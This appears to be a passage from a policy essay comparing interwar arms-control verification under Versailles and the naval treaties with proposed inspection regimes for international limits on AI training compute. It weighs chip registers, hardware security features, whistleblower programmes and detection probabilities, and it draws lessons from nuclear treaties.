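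Money might help a little. At the earlier figure of about $31,000 per chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s is worth $31 million. An informer who revealed it would receive $775,000 at the Control Commission's rate of 2.5 per cent, without its cap. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty in large cases. An engineer in an authoritarian country would probably care more about getting out safely with their family. The inspectorate could offer resettlement, and staff could ask for it in their private interviews with inspectors.

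### Inspections that nobody has to request

The League never used its right to investigate, partly because doing so required a government to accuse Germany. Modern treaties have a similar weakness. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, note that states have historically not called for special inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose starting inspections automatically when monitoring data on computing looks abnormal. France had wanted something similar at Versailles, though its plan still required someone to establish that a violation had occurred.

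Their proposal starts with continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when something looked wrong or a government asked. For an agreement with many parties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. Institutions make much more use of remote monitoring, and their findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

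An automatic trigger will sometimes send inspectors to an honest site. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 declared sites, five of which are cheating. Each month the monitoring flags 80 per cent of the cheating sites and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest. Inspectors would make about 14 visits a month, and four of them would find a violation. That is a light workload, since the Control Commission made more visits than that in a day. A visit would also be less of an insult, because most of the sites visited would be innocent.

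The triggers would matter especially under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which gives the American and Chinese governments vetoes. If both governments agreed on the thresholds in advance, neither would need to approve a particular visit. They would still argue over the thresholds, and a party could stage harmless anomalies to waste the inspectors' time. A trigger also would not help with a hidden site that sent no data to anyone.

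Hiring inspectors could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put salaries for international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A company could easily hire away the people who knew best how to inspect it.

### Penalties agreed in advance

The Versailles system gave the Allies few penalties between a diplomatic complaint and a military occupation. Britain often thought occupation too drastic for the offence, so the Allies increasingly did nothing. A smaller penalty that they were willing to use might have deterred Germany more than the threat of occupation did.

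The naval treaties relied on letting countries build more when another built too much, as they did in 1938. For AI, this remedy would suit governments that mainly fear falling behind a rival. It would make little sense to those that fear the technology itself, because they would be responding to a dangerous training run by starting another.

An AI agreement could set smaller penalties and link each to a particular finding. A site that refused entry could lose its electricity supply until inspectors got in. A party that could not account for a batch of chips could be barred from receiving new ones until it did. Larger violations could bring trade sanctions. These measures would take effect unless the parties voted to lift them. This would raise a, the chance of a response, because a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel would not have to act to impose them.

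Speed matters more with AI than it did with arms in the 1920s. A large data centre could finish a forbidden run within days, and no later penalty could remove the owner's knowledge of how to run the finished model. The most useful response is therefore to stop suspicious work first and investigate afterwards. Some of the stopped work would turn out to be innocent, and the agreement would be easier to keep if it compensated the owners of that work.

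No automatic rule can force a great power to accept its punishment, especially if that power makes its own chips. For the United States and China, the loss L would mainly be whatever the other could do in retaliation.

### Would China cheat as Germany did?

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, July 2026) that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect that American courts would enforce an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They compare this with Germany under Versailles and Soviet behaviour in the Cold War. They consider verification almost impossible because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes, and they propose that the United States instead deny China advanced chips, chipmaking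 tools and cloud access.

Scher and colleagues think an agreement could hold if both governments came to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves. They do not expect either side to trust the other, so their draft includes inspectors, registers and vetoes. Baker and colleagues also design their checks for states that might cheat. Andersson Sundén and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the two countries could agree.

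Dodge and Hochberg are right that secrecy would favour China. Journalists, lawsuits or employees who change jobs could expose a hidden American project, whereas a Chinese one would face much less of this risk. This is a reason to insist on foreign inspectors in both countries and to rely less on leaks.

Their use of Versailles is less convincing. They acknowledge that the other parties knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond, so the example shows a failure of enforcement more than of verification. China would also be in a different position from Germany, since it would negotiate the terms, send its own inspectors to American data centres and hold a veto. Japan in 1922 is a closer parallel but not a reassuring one, because Japan built overweight cruisers and left the naval treaties when they no longer suited its plans.

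The disagreement depends largely on what Chinese leaders would want from a limit. If they see advanced AI mainly as a source of national power, they have a strong reason to sign and cheat, and only fast detection and a credible response would stop them. If they also fear losing control of AI, cheating would expose them to the danger they signed the agreement to avoid.

Denying China the technology would still require catching cheats. Dodge and Hochberg concede that current export controls are leaky, and the smugglers who evade them use the same front companies and rented data centres that would threaten a treaty. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on key parts of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. The United States could therefore face the same choice by the mid-2030s, with much less technology to withhold.

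## Which verification tools would have caught each evasion

Germany, Italy and Japan evaded the interwar limits in six main ways. For each, the table lists what exposed it at the time, what could have exposed it, its AI counterpart, and the tool best suited to catching that counterpart. The last column estimates how soon governments could use that tool against a state that wanted to cheat.

| Evasion route | What exposed it at the time | What could have exposed it | AI counterpart | Best AI tool | Readiness |
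|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding stock before the count | Searches and paid tips, in part | A list of weapons from factory records | Chips left out of the baseline declaration | Chip register built from makers' sales records | Under a year for new chips, longer for those already sold |
| Testing abroad | An aircraft maker who had lost money, then the press | Port records and a right to visit the host country | Training on rented or foreign chips | Audits of what cloud companies supply to each customer | About a year, if the host country agrees |
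| Front companies | Financial journalists and, years later, the New York Times | Bank audits and tracing of owners | Shell firms that buy chips | Chip register, with checks on each buyer's owners and business | Partly in use |
| Keeping know-how | A telephone directory and attachés' reports, in part | Mobilisation plans and full officer lists | Research teams, code and model files | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Soon, but with unknown reliability |
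| Conversion | The finished carriers and bombers | Inspection of hulls and drawings during construction | Inference sites that switch to training | Slow links between groups of chips, plus network taps and power sensors | Slow links need minor changes to existing equipment; taps and sensors are in early tests |
| False measurement | A British dry dock in one case, often nothing until after the war | Measuring the hull with access to the fuel tanks | Under-reported training compute | Re-running parts of a declared run | Early tests; still needs a data centre that both sides trust |

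### Strong and weak matches

The interwar cases are most useful for understanding hidden stock and front companies. Both evasions require a cheat to obtain or keep physical goods that came from a known factory, so the seller's records can contradict the buyer's. The tools for detecting these evasions are also the closest to ready. One is to compare a buyer's declared use of chips with its line of business, which Avellar and Grunewald classify as relatively established, cheap and not invasive.

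Verification tools are also well suited to catching false measurement, and AI inspectors would have an advantage over interwar naval attachés. An attaché could not build a second cruiser to check its weight, but inspectors can repeat a small part of a training run and compare the results.

The parallel with testing abroad is mainly legal, since inspectors would again have no rights in a country outside the agreement. The physical evidence is much weaker than it was in 1925, when fifty fighters had to pass through a port. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking customs records for imports of chips far beyond what a country's declared sites need. This could reveal a host country building new data centres, but not one renting out chips it already had.

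The comparison is least useful for conversion and know-how. Even a slow observer could notice a shipyard working on a carrier for a year, but a data centre can switch uses in hours. Research is even harder to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges it more difficult to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few of them. The paper suggests watching bank records for chip rentals and hiring. It also proposes that national leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. The German court that convicted Ossietzky, by contrast, put loyalty to the state first.

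### The six-layer proposal

No single tool covers all six routes. The fullest plan for combining them comes from Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, an American research organisation, who drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They break verification into four questions:

- Did the declared computing happen as the party described it?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
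- Does the party have other chips that it has not declared?

They define a layer as a set of similar tools that could answer all four questions without the other layers. They think states could eventually build six such layers.

| Layer | How it would work | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip keeps a signed record of every job it runs | Chip security that a hostile state cannot break, and probably new chips |
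| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Taps that both sides trust; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power and other sensors | Sensors show how hard the chips worked, and inspectors re-run some of the declared jobs | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted data centres and better estimates of how fast each job should run |
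| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Legal protection and regular contact with inspectors |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Little that is new, though results are hard to share |

The chip-based layer would give the most detailed view. When a chip starts, secure boot checks its system software and blocks anything unapproved. That software issues a signed certificate for each job, stating which model, code and data the chip used. Inspectors compare the certificates with the party's declaration, and the software prevents the party from deleting any that contradict it. Manufacturers could deal with hidden chips by making each chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new licence.

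All this depends on security that today's chips probably lack. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data would cost about $600 billion.

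Taps and sensors avoid some of this, because engineers could fit them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But a precise system might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. The inspectors would also need somewhere to analyse the data, such as the proposed trusted data centres, where they would supply and guard the computers while the inspected party controlled what information left the building. Even then, Baker and colleagues expect these layers to miss relatively small amounts of undeclared computing.

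The three layers that rely on people could start soonest and would also protect the technical ones. A state that wanted to sabotage a chip's security would probably need help from inside the manufacturer. One expert told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip design normally passes through several levels of approval and leaves a paper trail. But nobody knows how often members of a loyal, well-chosen team would talk.

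Baker and colleagues also list fifteen supplementary tools, which they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on. Several of these would have worked best against Germany and Japan. Financial audits could have exposed Lohmann's fund, and checks on a building's design resemble the hull inspections that might have revealed Japan's future carriers. The ranking may still be right for the proposal, which covers thousands of chips running for months. Its main difficulty is finding out what a known machine is doing, whereas the interwar inspectors mostly had to find the machines.

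A rational cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, the cheat will use a hidden site, and the system's real detection rate will be about 30 per cent. The Allies could search any building in Germany, so the German army put its flying school in Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union.

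### How long the missing parts would take

Scher and Thiergart's catalogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finished in November 2024 and posted online in June 2025, covers many of the same tools but adds rough estimates of how long they would take to design and introduce. It is organised around three goals: locating chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

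| Tool | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Unique identity for each chip | High | 1–3 years |
| Cameras, seals and other signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Secure digital signing inside the chip | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Enclosures that destroy the chip if someone opens them | Medium | 1–5 years |
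| Secure processor beside each chip, full version | Medium | 2–5 years |

These times assume that governments worldwide have the kind of political will the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Anything that requires new AI chips takes more than a year longer, because the new chips must first make up a large share of those in use.

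The effort so far has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for work on secure processors and similar devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more in 2025 for hardware-based tools. So the two years since the catalogue appeared should not count as two years of progress on its schedule.

Some verification hardware now exists. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a summer 2026 post by Amodo, which builds these tools, describes a pilot system for re-running declared work, with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This is the right kind of test, but results from a rack may not hold in a data centre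 with 10,000 chips and a hostile owner.

Other surveys also find that the tools a treaty most needs are not the most feasible ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorted 20 hardware tools by feasibility. Most of the feasible ones monitor chips or help with administrative enforcement. On-chip meters for training compute, proofs that a training run happened as declared, and hardware off-switches are still being researched. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes tools of varying maturity that need more research and testing before the two countries could accept them.

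Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites, where the power can be cut as a last resort. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention has gone to these sites, and that searches for hidden chips would fail first as limits got stricter. But they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other, and cutting the power is simple only if the government allows it.

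### What other arms treaties provide for

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament gave about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals two days to work with its data on arms treaties. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They counted the tools in each agreement and gave credit for deep access, independent inspectors, automatic inspections, satellites and similar means, and coverage of more stages of a weapon's life.

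START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.7), all between Washington and Moscow, scored highest. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed 13.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. Miars and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. Two equal rivals can each demand strict inspection of the other, whereas treaties with many members tend to have weaker rules.

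That explanation fits the American and Soviet treaties well but not the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which came fourth with 48.8. Iran was far weaker than the powers it negotiated with, and it accepted intrusive inspection in return for relief from sanctions. A country without its own chip industry might similarly accept inspection in return for chips.

The score also measures what an agreement provides for rather than what happened. By the same criteria, Versailles would have scored very well on access, since inspectors could go anywhere. It would have scored badly on triggers for automatic inspections, because after 1927 only a vote of the League's Council could start an investigation. Miars and colleagues single out access and triggers as the two most important features. For AI, they expect reporting duties and triggers to be feasible but deep access to be much harder. The draft agreement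 by Scher and colleagues depends on deep access.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, uses the same centre's data to classify 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The exact counts should be treated with some caution, because the paper includes the SALT agreements of the 1970s in its account of independent inspection, although the two sides checked those mainly by satellite. But the decline since the 1990s is clear enough, and an AI agreement with strong inspections would have to reverse it.

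### Combining tools

No tool in the first table is reliable alone, so every serious proposal combines several. If three tools catch a violation with probabilities d1, d2 and d3, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − d1)(1 − d2)(1 − d3)

If each tool has a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and the tools work independently, the chance that at least one of three detects it is 1 − 0.6^3, or 78.4 per cent. With five tools, the chance rises to 92 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret nuclear weapons programme that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) takes from assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

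The calculation is wrong if the same event can disable all the tools. Suppose this happens with probability s, and each tool still catches 40 per cent of violations overall. When the shared failure does not occur, each tool must then succeed with probability 0.4 / (1 − s), so

P = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − 0.4 / (1 − s))^3]

| Chance of a shared failure (s) | Violations that three tools catch |
|---|---|
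| 0 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 40% |

In the last row the second and third tools add nothing, because they fail whenever the first one does.

The 1920s were closer to the bottom of this table than the top. The three Allied commissions all worked through German liaison officers and could not inspect outside Germany, and the Ruhr crisis halted almost all their inspections at once, so a fourth commission would have helped very little.

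Several AI tools have the same problem, so the six layers of verification are less independent than they appear. Wasil and colleagues point out that a cheat could disguise a data centre's heat and electricity use by putting it inside a power station. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, identity and record of work. A small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would probably be hard for spies to penetrate. A government that expelled the inspectors would shut down most of the layers, leaving national intelligence.

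But evading one tool sometimes makes another more likely to work. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat who hid chips underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such sites, whose staff could report the project.

More tools also mean more false alarms. Three independent tools that each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest sites would together flag about 14 per cent of them.

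### Catching a violation before breakout

A detection rate means little without a time limit. Suppose the three independent tools have a 78.4 per cent chance of catching a continuing violation within a year, and that the risk of discovery is the same every day. Over t years, the chance of catching it is

P(t) = 1 − 0.216^t

Such a system would have had a 90 per cent chance of noticing Germany treble its army over the eighteen months it needed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, which would give the system just over a 1 per cent chance of noticing. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, the same site would need nine and a half months to reach it, and the chance would be 70 per cent.

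Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for detection that is reliable and comes before the cheat gains a meaningful advantage. One way is to watch for preparations. A party that spent six months buying chips and fitting out a secret site would face a 54 per cent chance of discovery before it trained anything. A chip register is valuable partly because it can help expose cheating during those months.

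Slowing the training run itself also makes detection more likely. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch a three-day run to 300 days and raise the chance of detection to about 72 per cent. This is a reason to prefer slow network links to better sensors at declared sites.

### Where the comparison with the interwar years breaks down

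Even with a good tank design, Germany needed years and a great deal of steel to build a thousand tanks, and the Allies could in principle have destroyed them. A developer that completes one forbidden training run can copy the resulting model to as many places as it likes, at almost no cost. AI inspectors who miss that run could have no way to recover, whereas the interwar inspectors had years to catch what they first missed.

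Technical progress is also much faster in AI than it was in battleships. The Washington Treaty's limit on battleships lasted nearly fifteen years, and a 35,000-ton ship of 1936 was better than one of 1922 but still the same kind of weapon. If training became only three times more efficient each year, a fixed limit on training compute would weaken almost five-million-fold over fourteen years. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a given ability indefinitely. They propose using it to monitor the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before others can build the same systems.

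Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, stress that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Krupp and Junkers were private too, but their secret military work depended heavily on the German armed forces for money and orders. An AI company could break a limit without its government's knowledge, so inspectors would have to work out who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations on their own territory. Failure to report something they should have seen is evidence that they were involved.

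Chip production is the one major difference that clearly favours inspectors. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines. Unlike Germany's arms makers, most of these companies are outside the country that might cheat, so neither Washington nor Beijing could easily falsify their records. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today, although secret production would become easier if a forbidden run needed fewer or simpler chips.

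Germany had to accept inspectors because it had lost the war, whereas the United States and China could refuse them. The naval powers never invited inspectors. Neither interwar regime therefore shows what happens when rivals of similar strength agree to inspect each other.

### The nuclear precedent

The American and Soviet missile treaties do show this, and they are probably the better guide to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) reviewed three kinds of agreement: promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker was later lead author on the six-layer proposal. The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Some failures may remain undiscovered, but this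 record is still far better than that of the 1920s.

The weaker systems that came before them did fail, in a way General Nollet's inspectors would have recognised. The IAEA at first concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting the country. Governments then made it much easier for the agency to visit suspect sites, and it now relies on tips from national intelligence services to find them. An AI inspectorate that looked only at declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's early mistake.

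Nuclear inspectors have a great physical advantage because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and making enough of the right kind is the hardest step in building a bomb. AI chips are made in the millions and give off only heat. Missile inspectors did face a problem somewhat like telling inference from training, because the banned Soviet SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25 from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and argue that AI has no comparable test for whether a system is dangerous. A test for whether a chip is training a model may be more realistic, and the experiments with power sensors are an early attempt at one.

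Past nuclear agreements give reason to hope that concerns about secrecy can be overcome. Nearly every country has told inspectors where its nuclear energy sites are, and the two superpowers told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Companies will object to showing inspectors their chips, but governments have disclosed more sensitive information when they thought the danger was great enough.

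Baker also found that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear sites. The superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. This is a reason to start AI verification with a chip register and a few inspected data centres, even though such a system would have obvious gaps. Baker thinks that with this preparation, and with ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, the main obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame.

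His conclusion applies to training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it may not hold for a ceiling as low as the draft's. The nuclear systems also took decades to mature, and there may not be that much time for AI. AI could also make nuclear verification harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models a future in which AI rapidly improves the means of concealment while inspectors' budgets and methods stay the same.
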